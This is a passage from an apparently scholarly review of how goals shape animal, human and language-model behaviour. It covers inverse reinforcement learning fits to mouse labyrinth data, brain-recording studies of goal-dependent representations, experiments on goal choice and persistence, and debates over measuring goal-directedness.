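Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe a mouse's rewards as a mixture of "goal maps", each assigning a reward to every node. The mixture changes gradually as the mouse becomes tired or less thirsty. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map centred on the water and one on the entrance, which led to the home cage. Ashwood and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents with known rewards, which it recovered well, apart from an unknown constant that does not affect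 behaviour. Amir and colleagues report no such test of their own fit.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) compares the two groups of mice. The thirsty ones seemed to head for the water and then return to the entrance once they had drunk enough. The others seemed to alternate between exploring and being tired. This comparison is more informative than one with random choices because the researchers already knew which mice were thirsty. However, it does not isolate the effect of thirst, since the two groups also differed in whether there was any water to find.

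The most recent of these studies, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), models a mouse as switching between a few distinct goals, each with its own rewards. A small neural network infers the active goal from the mouse's past moves. With three goals in the model, the thirsty mice appeared to be looking for water, going home or exploring.

On runs left out of the fitting, the model had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per move, so it typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52 per cent. The best earlier model, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reached −0.73, or about 48 per cent. With a single unchanging goal, the new model reached 42 per cent.

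The mice's moves are easier to predict if we assume their goals can change, but it is less clear how many goals they have. Sheng and colleagues chose three, partly because the task has two obvious aims, drinking and going home, and partly to match earlier work. Prediction kept improving as they allowed more goals, to about 59 per cent with six, though by smaller amounts.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from the spontaneous behaviour of mice and compares them with dopamine levels recorded at the same time, as a check independent of the behaviour. The correlation was modest, at about 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine. However, the method inferred those rewards from behaviour alone.

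None of these studies explains why a mouse should divide the labyrinth into those 127 nodes, and different rewards can fit the same behaviour. But the studies set a standard that a goal-based analysis could meet. If telic-state theory assigned a probability to each choice, researchers could test its fitted goals on new sessions and compare them directly with fitted rewards.

### A prediction about places and times

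To separate their theory from reward learning, Amir and colleagues use their example of an animal that must visit a series of places within set times to get a pellet. They predict that an agent using telic states will learn this task faster than one that learns its states from reward, because the telic agent groups all the successful runs together. They also expect it to adapt more easily if the experimenter moves the food. Nobody has yet tested either prediction on animals.

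The argument assumes that the rat represents its own goal in enough detail. A hungry rat wants the pellet, but at first it does not know that the pellet depends on visiting places in a particular sequence. If there are six places and the sequence has five steps, random visits produce it on average once in 7,776 attempts, even without time limits. Until the first success, a telic agent has no successful run to group with others. Amir and colleagues suggest that the agent could then replay the most relevant runs from memory, but reward learners can do the same.

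Their other argument, that a reward learner would need too many states, does apply to a learner that lists every possible history. The model by Ke and colleagues lets rewards depend on earlier positions, and remembering two positions in the labyrinth already takes 127² = 16,129 states. Three would take about two million. Sheng and colleagues avoid listing histories by using a network that has about 50,000 adjustable numbers and learns what to remember. It predicted the mice's behaviour better, in a labyrinth that also had a time limit. The network describes recorded behaviour and does not learn the task itself, but it shows that a reward model with memory need not grow exponentially with the length of the history.

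A fair test would compare telic-state theory with a reward learner that has a good memory. Learning speed alone would not distinguish them, because a modeller can adjust details that affect how fast either one learns. A better approach is to change what the rat wants and see which parts of the task it still tracks.

Suppose a rat has to visit three ports in order. It earns a grain pellet if it reaches the second port within ten seconds of the first, and a sugar pellet if it reaches the third within ten seconds of the second. While it wants both, it should hurry both times. The experimenter then feeds it grain until it wants no more, and tests it without any pellets. A model-free learner with a memory for time would keep hurrying to the second port. A telic agent with a model of the task would hurry only to the third, but so would a model-based reward learner that predicts grain and sugar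 separately.

To tell those two accounts apart, the experimenter could train other rats that are already full of grain, so that only the second time limit matters to them. If their goal determines what they notice, they should learn little about the first. The experimenter would later make them hungry, let them taste grain again in that state, and return them to the task. Rats that had ignored the first time limit would then have to discover it, whereas a planner whose states included both limits from the start would already know about it and would hurry to the second port at once.

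This experiment could test telic-state theory only if Amir and colleagues specified what happens to the details that a goal makes irrelevant. Their agent has a model of its environment as well as its telic states. If the model keeps the link between hurrying and grain, the telic agent would also hurry at once and make the same choices as the planner.

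## Brain recordings and human learning experiments

If goals shape what an agent represents, as goal-centred theories claim, the same scene should produce different brain activity under different goals. In their 2023 review, Molinaro and Collins find evidence of this in the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. They suggest that goals may influence even the areas that first process what the eyes see.

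### What telic-state theory predicts about the brain

Amir and colleagues make two main predictions, which they call speculative. The first is that brain activity for equally good experiences should become more alike at higher, more conceptual levels of processing. For example, two hand movements towards the same button will produce different activity in regions that control movement, but the activity should be more similar at higher levels. The second is that the brain should encode state and value together. When the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex represents a task, its activity should always vary with preference-related activity, for example in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers usually associate with value.

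An ordinary value model, such as standard reinforcement learning, predicts some of the same results. If two routes lead to the same pellet, they have the same value, so a region that represents value should respond to both in the same way. The model treats states and values as separate quantities, but that doesn't require separate neurons. Stronger evidence for telic states would be a region that tracks the animal's situation and stops distinguishing two situations once the difference no longer matters to the animal's goal.

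### The same dots, judged by colour or by motion

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaque monkeys to watch a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The strengths of the motion and colour signals varied randomly from trial to trial. When the monkeys judged motion, their choices depended strongly on motion and only weakly on colour, and the reverse held when they judged colour.

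Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. Most responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, so the researchers analysed them as a population. They looked for three patterns of activity across the population, one that varied with motion, one with colour and one with the coming choice. Information about the irrelevant feature still reached the prefrontal cortex, and selection of the relevant feature seemed to happen there, in the same circuit that accumulated evidence for the choice.

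A monkey judging motion earns the same reward whether the leftward-moving dots are mostly red or mostly green, so the two experiences are equally good for its current goal. The monkeys' prefrontal cortex still registered the colour, which counts against the idea that the brain discards whatever a goal makes irrelevant. However, Amir and colleagues predict only that representations of equally good experiences tend to converge. The monkeys also had a reason to keep track of both features, because the next cue might require them to judge colour.

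Researchers still disagree about where the selection happens. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two kinds of model to prefrontal recordings from monkeys. In one, the cue changed how the prefrontal circuit processed its inputs, and in the other it subtly changed the inputs themselves. Both fitted equally well. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports data that rule out a complete block on irrelevant evidence, but notes that several other studies support one.

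### Objects for lighting a fire or anchoring a boat

Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, asked people to imagine crashing a cargo plane on a desert island. To escape, they could light a fire to attract rescuers or anchor a small boat until morning. The participants rated how useful each of 120 everyday objects would be for each goal. The next day they did a task during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. On most trials they imagined using one object for the current goal, and on the rest they chose between two.

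The analysis covered 30 people. An object's usefulness for one goal was only weakly correlated with its usefulness for the other (r = 0.12). For instance, a wooden chair burns well, but a metal chair makes a better anchor. People's choices followed an object's usefulness for the current goal, not its usefulness for the other goal or its price.

Castegnetti and colleagues then compared the fine-grained patterns of brain activity for every pair of objects. Across much of the visual system, the same object produced similar patterns under both goals. In three prefrontal regions, including the ventromedial and orbitofrontal cortex, two objects produced similar patterns if they were about equally useful for the current goal. Some visual areas and the hippocampus also showed this effect, so perception and usefulness were not neatly divided between regions.

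The prefrontal result fits the convergence prediction, since objects that serve a goal equally well become more alike. But usefulness is value under a particular goal, so Niv, Joel and Dayan's account of motivation, in which an outcome's utility depends on the current motive, would predict the same pattern. The experiment rules out the view that the brain gives each object one fixed value, which most reward theorists do not hold.

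A further analysis fits the ordinary value model better. The researchers trained a computer program to tell high from low usefulness from brain activity under one goal, then tested it under the other. Using activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, it was right 52.0 per cent of the time, about the same as under the goal it was trained on (51.8 per cent). Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the effect is small. If it is real, this region represents "very useful" in a similar way whatever the object is useful for. An ordinary value model predicts a common scale of this kind. Telic-state theory doesn't, because each goal has its own ordering and the theory gives no way to compare a good anchor with good firewood.

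Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated goals from rewards by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option instead of the best. How well an option matched the instruction explained choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was, which supports goal-centred theories. In many earlier studies, people were asked only for the best option, so the effects of goals and rewards could not be separated. The researchers also found distinct signals of expected reward, which suggests that the brain still tracked reward separately from the goal.

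### Goals and maps of space

Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus*, scanned 27 people while they moved a character through four connected rooms arranged in a square. Each room contained a boulder, and two of the boulders hid rewards. A picture at the start of each trial indicated whether the rewards lay in a north–south pair of rooms or an east–west pair, but not which pair. Participants had to learn what the pictures meant. After checking the first boulder, they could work out which way to go, and they did so correctly about 75 per cent of the time.

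Activity in the parietal and prefrontal cortex preserved the square layout of the rooms, but activity in the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex compressed it along one axis. When the rewards lay north and south of each other, the patterns for the north and south rooms became more alike, and when the rewards lay east and west, the patterns for the east and west rooms did. This compression was absent before people reached the first boulder, when they could not yet know where to go. People with more compression in the hippocampus chose the right direction more often (r = 0.43).

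Of the human studies described here, this one comes closest to showing that a goal changes how the brain represents situations. Value alone would not explain the effect, because any of the four rooms could hold a reward under either picture. But the effect could arise even if the brain still distinguished the rooms. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues reproduced it with a model in which each place cell (a neuron that fires when an animal is in a particular spot) responds partly to the current location and partly to the destination. Activity is then similar for someone in the north room heading south and someone in the south room heading north, because both combine the same two places. A standard learner whose states include its destination could behave in the same way.

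Recordings from individual neurons in rats show more precisely how a goal and a map can coexist. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,861 hippocampal neurons from nine rats on a straight track with ten water wells. The rats ran between three rewarded wells, one at each end and one near the middle. The middle reward stayed at one well for a block of trials, moved to another well for a second block, and returned to the original well for a third.

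The map of the track barely changed between blocks. A program that estimated the rat's position from its neurons was off by 12.7 cm on average when the researchers fitted it to each block separately, and by 12.6 cm when they fitted it to all three together. Yet many neurons that kept their preferred location changed how strongly they fired there when the middle well moved. The neurons' combined activity differed about twice as much between the first and second blocks as between the first and third, which shared wells, so the passage of time does not explain the change. The pattern that distinguished the goals was nearly independent of the patterns that distinguished places.

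This result resembles splitting the maze's junction into two states, one for hunger and one for thirst. The rats' neurons kept the places distinct and added information about which wells gave rewards. Nothing suggests that the neurons stopped distinguishing places whose differences were irrelevant to the goal. Human and rat hippocampi might differ here, but fMRI averages over so many neurons that two separate signals could look like one compressed map.

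Golipour and colleagues then silenced a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. The current set of wells could then be decoded from hippocampal activity with 65.6 per cent accuracy, down from 72.8, while the map of positions stayed intact. The rats performed about as well as before (86.5 per cent correct, compared with 89.5). They therefore did not need a full-strength goal signal to pursue the goal, at least on a simple track that rats can also master without a working hippocampus.

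The rats' neural activity also showed signs of planning. In the three seconds before a rat set off for the middle well, its place cells often fired in rapid sequences that traced the route ahead, mostly stopping around the well. The sequences shifted when the well moved. Amir and colleagues suggest that an animal might plan by simulating possible experiences and checking which telic state they lead to. These sequences could be such simulations, but any planner with a model of the track could also use them.

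The prediction that state and value always go together has mixed support. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* reports that place cells did not respond to a goal's value when rats chose between two goals. It also reviews earlier studies, some of which found extra activity at goals while others found none. Amir and colleagues cite evidence that prefrontal regions carry value and map-like information at the same time, but a stable map that does not vary with value is a counterexample to the prediction.

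Some neurons represent the animal's goal. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, found neurons in rats that indicated the next destination before the rat started to run. When the rat was about to make a mistake, they indicated the wrong destination it was heading for, so they followed the rat's own target rather than the place where the experimenter had put the reward. Goals can also alter the activity of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* cites this finding in rodents and reports a similar change in people searching for a concept.

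### Learning and perceiving without a goal

In *Goal-free sensory encoding and learning*, a reply to Molinaro and Collins's review, Smit, Quek and colleagues at Western Sydney University argue that much of perception does not depend on goals. They cite studies that recorded electrical activity from the scalp, a method that times brain responses to within a few milliseconds, whereas fMRI blurs together several seconds. Effects of the observer's task are modest and usually appear no earlier than 150 to 200 milliseconds after an image.

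In one of these studies, people saw two overlapping striped patterns and had to report the orientation of only one. Early brain activity represented both orientations equally, and the relevant one was represented more strongly only after about 230 milliseconds. In another study, people looked passively at pictures of things such as plants and waves, judged whether the things were alive, or judged whether they could move. Early brain responses were much the same in all three tasks.

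Smit and colleagues also argue that useful representations can form without any goal. Some artificial neural networks contain units that respond to faces before any training. Others learn only which images resemble one another, yet organise objects by size and by whether they are animate, much as the human visual system does. These networks show that such learning is possible. Smit and colleagues call it plausible that the brain relies on it, though this is harder to establish.

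The objection limits Molinaro and Collins's claim more than it refutes it. A representation that changes after 230 milliseconds can still guide a choice that takes a second, and Smit and colleagues accept that goals direct attention and influence later processing. The objection weakens telic-state theory even less, because Amir and colleagues already expect equally good experiences to differ at the sensory level. It may even help them, since goal-free learning could supply the list of possible observations that their theory takes as given. They would then have to partly retract their reply that goals also shape those observations.

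### Turning a neutral picture into a reward

Goals seem to influence rewards even more than they influence perception. Molinaro and Collins cite a 2022 study by Samuel McDougle and colleagues in which people could immediately treat a new, neutral outcome as a reward and learn from it, as long as it matched their current goal. This is hard to explain if a reward must either meet a bodily need, as food does, or become linked to something that does, as money has.

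Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this flexibility impairs learning. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures, and saw each picture twelve times. In some blocks, a correct press earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled "goal" and the other "nongoal", and a correct press produced the goal image. Both kinds of feedback carried the same information.

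The first experiment had 54 participants and varied the number of pairs of images in a block from one to four. People learned less well from images than from points, even with a single pair, and performance fell as the number of pairs grew. Yet each trial involved only one pair, and people recognised the goal image equally well regardless of the number of pairs. Molinaro and Collins conclude that holding a goal in working memory, the limited store for information currently in use, takes up capacity that learning also needs.

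With more pairs, people also saw each image less often and had more chances to confuse one image with another, so the second experiment, with 51 participants, kept the number of images constant. Each block used eight figures that varied in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In compressible blocks, one feature identified every goal image; for instance, all the filled figures were goals. In incompressible blocks, people had to combine all three features. They learned better in the compressible blocks (p = 0.002). Molinaro and Collins propose that people gradually replace a list of goal images with a simple rule and store that rule in long-term memory, which frees their working memory for learning.

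People clearly seem to benefit from a simple rule, but it is less certain that the rule is transferred to long-term memory. The goal images in compressible blocks also looked more alike, differing from each other in 1.3 features on average compared with 2 in incompressible blocks, which could have made them easier to recognise. Participants had to press a separate key to collect each goal image or point, and those who sped up most at this from one condition to another also tended to improve most in learning. This fits the proposed transfer to long-term memory, but it would also fit easier recognition.

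Neither telic-state theory nor an ordinary value model predicts the added difficulty. All goal images are equally good to someone who wants them, so under both theories they belong together whether or not a simple rule describes them. Both theories would also need to account for how hard it is to recognise a success.

Animals may not share this ability. In Balleine's experiments, rats had to taste a food while hungry before hunger raised its value for them, whereas these participants needed only a label. The comparison is not quite fair, because rats cannot be told that a picture is now their goal. Molinaro and Collins note in their review that monkeys will work on puzzles for long periods without any food reward. Some animals therefore find outcomes rewarding that meet no bodily need, but this does not show that they can make any outcome rewarding at will.

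### Which goals people choose

In the experiments above, the researchers set the goals. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues let 175 people choose their own goals in an online alchemy game. On each of 144 trials, players picked one of six potions to make, tried a sequence of ingredients, and saw whether the flask filled. Each potion had one correct recipe, which never changed. Players earned no payment for succeeding.

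A rule that selects goals by learning progress, such as the one for autotelic agents, gives little guidance here at first, because a player's success rate stays at zero until the recipe is found. Each failure nevertheless rules out a possibility. Molinaro and colleagues call this hidden improvement latent learning progress, and track it for an unsolved potion with

share left to try = 1 − (sequences tried / possible sequences)

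A player who has tried 9 of the 12 possible sequences for a two-ingredient potion has a fraction of 0.25 left to try. Once the player finds the recipe, this fraction drops to 0.

The researchers compared five models of how people chose. The best one combined the player's success rate with latent progress and accounted for an estimated 63 per cent of participants. A version that also included whether potions shared parts of their recipes accounted for 22 per cent, and one that used ordinary learning progress for 12 per cent. People tended to choose potions they had not yet mastered but were close to solving. They also chose each four-ingredient potion 19 per cent of the time and each two-ingredient potion 15 per cent, although they succeeded less often with the four-ingredient ones.

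Many players stayed with one potion until they solved it. They could have done this by simply repeating their last choice, without being attracted to nearly solved potions. To check this, Molinaro and colleagues added a tendency to repeat choices to their models, and the models' ranking stayed the same. A group of eight players instead mostly kept making the few potions they had already mastered.

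The results partly fit Gershman's proposal to choose goals by expected prediction error, since an unsolved potion can still surprise the player but a mastered one can't. The two proposals lead to different predictions when a player has ruled out all but one sequence. Latent progress is then strongest, but the player knows that the next attempt will work, so success should not surprise them. If players still prefer that potion to one with several sequences left, expected surprise cannot be the reason, unless they base their expectations only on past successes.

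No animal experiment described here offers a similar choice of goals. One could give monkeys several puzzle boxes, each with a fixed number of possible solutions, and see whether they return to the box for which they have ruled out the most solutions.

### Holding on to a goal

People are slow to give up a goal once they have chosen it. In one study described in Molinaro and Collins's review, participants planned a route on a grid to one of two equally distant targets. An apparently random disruption then moved them closer to the other target. They usually kept to their original target, although switching would have been faster. Distance cannot explain this persistence, so the result supports O'Reilly's claim that commitment changes how people treat alternatives.

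Economists often attribute such behaviour to sunk costs, the time or money a person has already spent and cannot get back. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, describes an experiment whose results sunk costs cannot fully explain. Adults and children chose between two goals, and learned what each would cost either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to keep their goal when they saw the costs, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

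Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that this stubbornness can be adaptive because it saves the effort of constantly reconsidering, protects long-term plans from passing temptations, and provides motivation when the real benefit is distant or abstract. Suppose a student spends ten minutes a day wondering whether to change her essay topic, and on one day in twenty finds a topic that would save her two hours. On average, she spends 200 minutes to save 120, so she would do better to stop looking.

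The same review describes an experiment by Holton and colleagues in which people worked towards a goal while its value and the values of the alternatives changed. People were more likely to abandon the goal when its value dropped than when an alternative improved by the same amount. A simple reward maximiser would treat the two changes alike, because it would consider only the difference in value. The most committed people were the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. This is behavioural evidence that a goal affects what people take in, but it does not establish whether commitment narrows attention or results from narrow attention.

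These experiments show that people persist even when doing so leaves them worse off. The claim that persistence benefits them in other situations still rests mostly on argument. If the claim is right, people should commit more firmly when reconsidering is demanding or when they expect temptation. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly list whether they do as an open question.

They also leave open whether other species become attached to goals. Foraging animals behave in a partly similar way. Their decisions to leave a feeding patch fit a rule of comparing the patch with a remembered average for the area, so they respond when their own patch gets worse but take little notice of any particular alternative. However, that rule doesn't require attachment to a choice. An experimenter could test for attachment by letting some rats choose between two patches and placing others directly in the patch they usually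 prefer. If the rats that chose stay longer as the food runs out, choosing has made a difference.

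## Deciding whether a system has a goal, and which one

An experimenter who tests whether rats become attached to a feeding patch already assumes that the rats have a goal, such as getting food. That assumption is usually safe for a hungry rat but less so for an unfamiliar animal or a computer program. Even a rat that runs straight to its food may be acting from habit. Researchers can test how well a goal predicts what a system does, look for the goal inside the system, or change the outcome and see how the system responds. These methods can give different answers for the same animal.

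### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people may attribute beliefs, desires and goals to a system when this helps them predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming it wants to win than by tracing the currents in the computer. The assumption can be useful even if no part of the program corresponds to wanting to win.

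MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a calculation. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. To measure how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this, they imagine a range of mice that pursue the cheese with different degrees of success. Each imaginary mouse is as random as its success rate allows, so the model assumes nothing else about it. The probability that it takes an action is

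exp(β × expected value of the action) / sum of exp(β × expected value) over all actions

where β describes how consistently it pursues the goal. If β is 0, it moves at random. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, a β of 0.69 sends it towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which matches the real mouse best.

The score is the average log probability that this imaginary mouse gives to the real mouse's moves, minus what a coin toss would give:

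0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

The score measures the evidence that a mouse is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. If a mouse goes to the cheese on 16 of 20 runs, that record is about 47 times more likely under the matching model than under random movement.

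However, chance is not the only alternative to a goal. Suppose a mouse always turns right out of habit, wherever the cheese is. Its score then depends on where the experimenter puts the cheese:

| Position of the cheese | Runs on which the mouse gets it | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0.69 |
| Right on 80% of runs | 80% | 0.19 |
| Equally often on each side | 50% | 0 |
| Always left | 0% | 0.69 |

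When the cheese is always on the right, the habit gets the top score. When the cheese is on the right 80 per cent of the time, the habit scores the same as the mouse that usually follows the cheese. The score returns to its maximum in the last row because MacDermott and colleagues also count consistently avoiding something as goal-directed. They mention that any behaviour that does worse than chance could instead get a negative score.

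They acknowledge that the score applies only to the conditions in which it is measured, and suggest that interventions might separate real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour. Researchers can't calculate the score from recordings alone, because they also need to know what other behaviour would have achieved.

If researchers have no particular goal in mind, they can try every goal that concerns a chosen set of outcomes and take the highest score. The result depends heavily on which outcomes they choose. If the set includes the mouse's own movements, the mouse with the habit gets the top score for wanting to turn right. Anything else whose behaviour is completely regular also gets the top score if its own actions are in the set. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out.

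### Looking for the goal inside the system

If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that wants it behaves the same as one that turns right out of habit, but their brains may differ. Researchers recording from rats have found neurons that indicate where a rat is about to run, even when it is making a mistake.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that this approach can work in general. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a sign of the goal in one may be absent from the other. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They cite recordings of mouse neurons that tracked progress through a task, which suggest that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

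They also trained up to 1,000 small artificial networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to work out from each network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. But connection strengths are like a wiring diagram, and most researchers who look for goals in brains or networks record activity while the system is working. The result is only weak evidence about whether such recordings can reveal a goal.

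A system may contain several goal representations that work against each other, so finding one is also not enough. Shea points out in *Representation and Agency* that accounts like Dennett's build in coherence, whereas accounts based on internal representations must add it as a further requirement.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined evidence from a language model's behaviour and its internal activity. They told the model to move through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the mazes made no significant difference to its performance, which counts against a fixed habit such as heading for one corner. But when a maze contained a key that served no purpose, the model picked it up on 17 per cent of runs. From the model's internal activity, the researchers recovered a rough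 map of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map.

A map of this kind could help distinguish a system that isn't pursuing the goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is. But the researchers had given the model its goal, so the study does not show that the method can discover an unknown goal. To establish that the model uses the map, they would have to alter the map and see whether the model's moves change.

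### Changing the outcome

If a mouse has learned only to turn right, rather than to seek the cheese, moving the cheese reveals this immediately. Devaluation and contingency degradation work in a similar way, and neither requires the experimenter to know how the brain represents a goal.

In principle, such experiments can even identify which goal an agent has. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 proof of this by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. They note that it assumes the agent sees its whole situation, pursues its goal optimally and adapts perfectly to new environments, and that the observer is free to design those environments. Rats do not meet these conditions, since incentive learning shows that they do not always adjust immediately even to being hungry.

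Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections to measuring goals from behaviour, mostly using variations on the example of a mouse seeking cheese. In one, the maze contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any, so all its behaviour scores zero, whether it is searching for cheese or wandering about.

MacDermott and colleagues could answer that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean that the goal is absent. Devaluation experiments provide a better answer. Experimenters run the crucial test without any pellets, yet rats that still want pellets press the lever more than rats that don't. Both groups would score zero on their measure because pressing has no effect on the food, but experimenters can tell what the rats want by comparing the groups.

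Another difficulty is that an animal may fail because it lacks the ability to succeed. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a proposal to measure a system's abilities and then how fully it uses them for a given task. Similarly, an experimenter can check whether a rat that fails a devaluation test still prefers the valued food when offered both foods.

The presence of other animals makes a goal even harder to identify. In one example, two mice are competing for cheese and one moves away from it. Neither the other mouse nor an observer can easily tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Intervening by testing the mouse alone would help here too, because it would then have no reason to bluff.

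### The problem of grain

A harder objection is that a goal can be described more or less finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard add possibilities such as wanting cheese now but not later, or wanting to stop other mice from eating it.

Judging goals by prediction alone tends to favour the narrower description. Suppose a maze has three arms containing cheddar, brie and nothing, and the mouse always picks the cheddar because it is slightly closer. If the goal is any cheese, the best prediction gives the cheddar and brie arms a probability of one half each, for a score of ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 nats. If the goal is cheddar, the score rises to ln 3 = 1.10 nats. The mouse therefore appears to want cheddar in particular, although it would accept any cheese.

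MacDermott and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation. As they enlarged the area that an agent had to reach, its score for the true goal fell, because success became easier and so provided less evidence. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area, as if that part alone were its goal.

They also prove that if cheese is the only link between the mouse's movements and its later hunger, the mouse scores at least as high for wanting cheese as for wanting relief from hunger. Watching the mouse for longer therefore cannot make relief from hunger the higher-scoring goal.

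Interventions can separate these goals by breaking the link between them:

| Change made by the experimenter | Still runs if it wants this piece? | Still runs if it wants any cheese? | Still runs if it wants relief from hunger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the cheese with another piece | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replaces the cheese with grain | No | No | Yes |
| Feeds the mouse grain until it is full | Yes | Yes | No |

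These predictions assume that the mouse can tell the foods apart and has learned what each is worth to it when hungry and when full.

No set of experiments can rule out every finer description of the mouse's goal, such as wanting cheese only on Tuesdays. Experiments on any scientific hypothesis have the same limit, and an experimenter can test a finer description whenever there is reason to take it seriously. If the mouse treats cheddar and brie alike in every test, there is little reason to say it wants one and not the other.

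Evidence about an animal's goal can also conflict. In the experiment with two actions in sequence, the rats performed the second action less after illness, which suggests that they no longer wanted sucrose, but they performed the first action as much as before, which suggests that they still did. No single goal, however finely described, fits both results. Explaining them requires asking what controls each action.

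### Is goal-directedness an objective property?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the framework chosen to describe it, and several descriptions may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

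The right-turning mouse's score of 0.69 nats depends on where the cheese is, which outcomes the researcher considers, and whether the researcher counts avoidance. It would therefore be a mistake to compare such scores between species as if they measured a property of each animal.

The conclusion is less convincing for experiments. Rats that refuse the pellets they earned by pressing a lever press less than rats that refuse the free pellets, whatever framework the experimenter prefers. People can disagree about whether to call this having a goal, but interventions can objectively answer narrower questions, such as whether lever pressing depends on the current value of a particular food.

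### What telic-state theory leaves open

In telic-state theory, a goal can be any complete and transitive ordering of experience distributions, so every behaviour perfectly satisfies at least one goal. One such goal ranks the distribution that the behaviour produces first and all others equal second. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this kind of trivial fit by leaving out actions. Amir and colleagues cannot easily do the same, because they treat actions as part of every experience and want to include goals such as a musician's interest in matching movements to sounds.

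The theory defines what a goal is but provides no test for which systems have one. For example, it does not exclude a glacier. One could treat the slope beneath the ice as the glacier's observation and each slide as its action, and an ordering that ranks lower ground as better would then fit its behaviour very well.

It also does not determine whether an ordering belongs to the animal or to the observer. Amir and colleagues criticise traditional models for viewing an animal's goals from the standpoint of an outside observer with preconceived ideas of what matters. Yet when they analysed recorded choices, they chose the three preferences a rat might have and fitted only the weights.

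Dennett could accept this, as long as the preferences predicted what the rats did. Prediction alone is not enough in telic-state theory, where a goal is supposed to determine which differences the animal takes into account. A preference that exists only in a researcher's description cannot do that. Researchers could test whether the animal itself has the preference by fitting a preference ordering in one task and seeing whether it predicts which differences the animal ignores in another.

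### Goals without a lasting agent, and shared goals

Amir and colleagues go further and suggest basing a theory of learning on goals without assuming a fixed, lasting agent. They argue that biological learning takes place at many levels, from cells to ecosystems, each with its own goals. They also note that people in a state of flow report thinking less about themselves, which might be easier to explain if the goal, rather than the self, organises behaviour.

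The theory can do without an agent that stays the same over time, but its mathematics still requires someone to draw a line between whatever is acting and its surroundings. Writing down an experience means separating incoming observations from outgoing actions, and a policy has to be the policy of something. A rat's body provides a natural boundary, but it is unclear what would count as an observation for an ecosystem.

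Goal-centred theories also allow a goal to extend beyond one brain when several agents pursue it together. Philosophers have usually explained joint action through special mental states such as shared intentions. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, propose collective goals as an alternative that does not depend on a particular mental mechanism. An ordering over what happens to both agents seems a natural way to express such a goal.

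But an ordering of this kind also fits agents that have no shared goal. If one of the two competing mice always gets the cheese, a joint ordering that ranks this result first describes the pair perfectly, even though the other mouse was trying to prevent it. Likewise, two people walking side by side to the park may be on an outing together or merely going the same way. A more informative test would be to delay one of them and see whether the other waits.

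### Function, learning and self-maintenance

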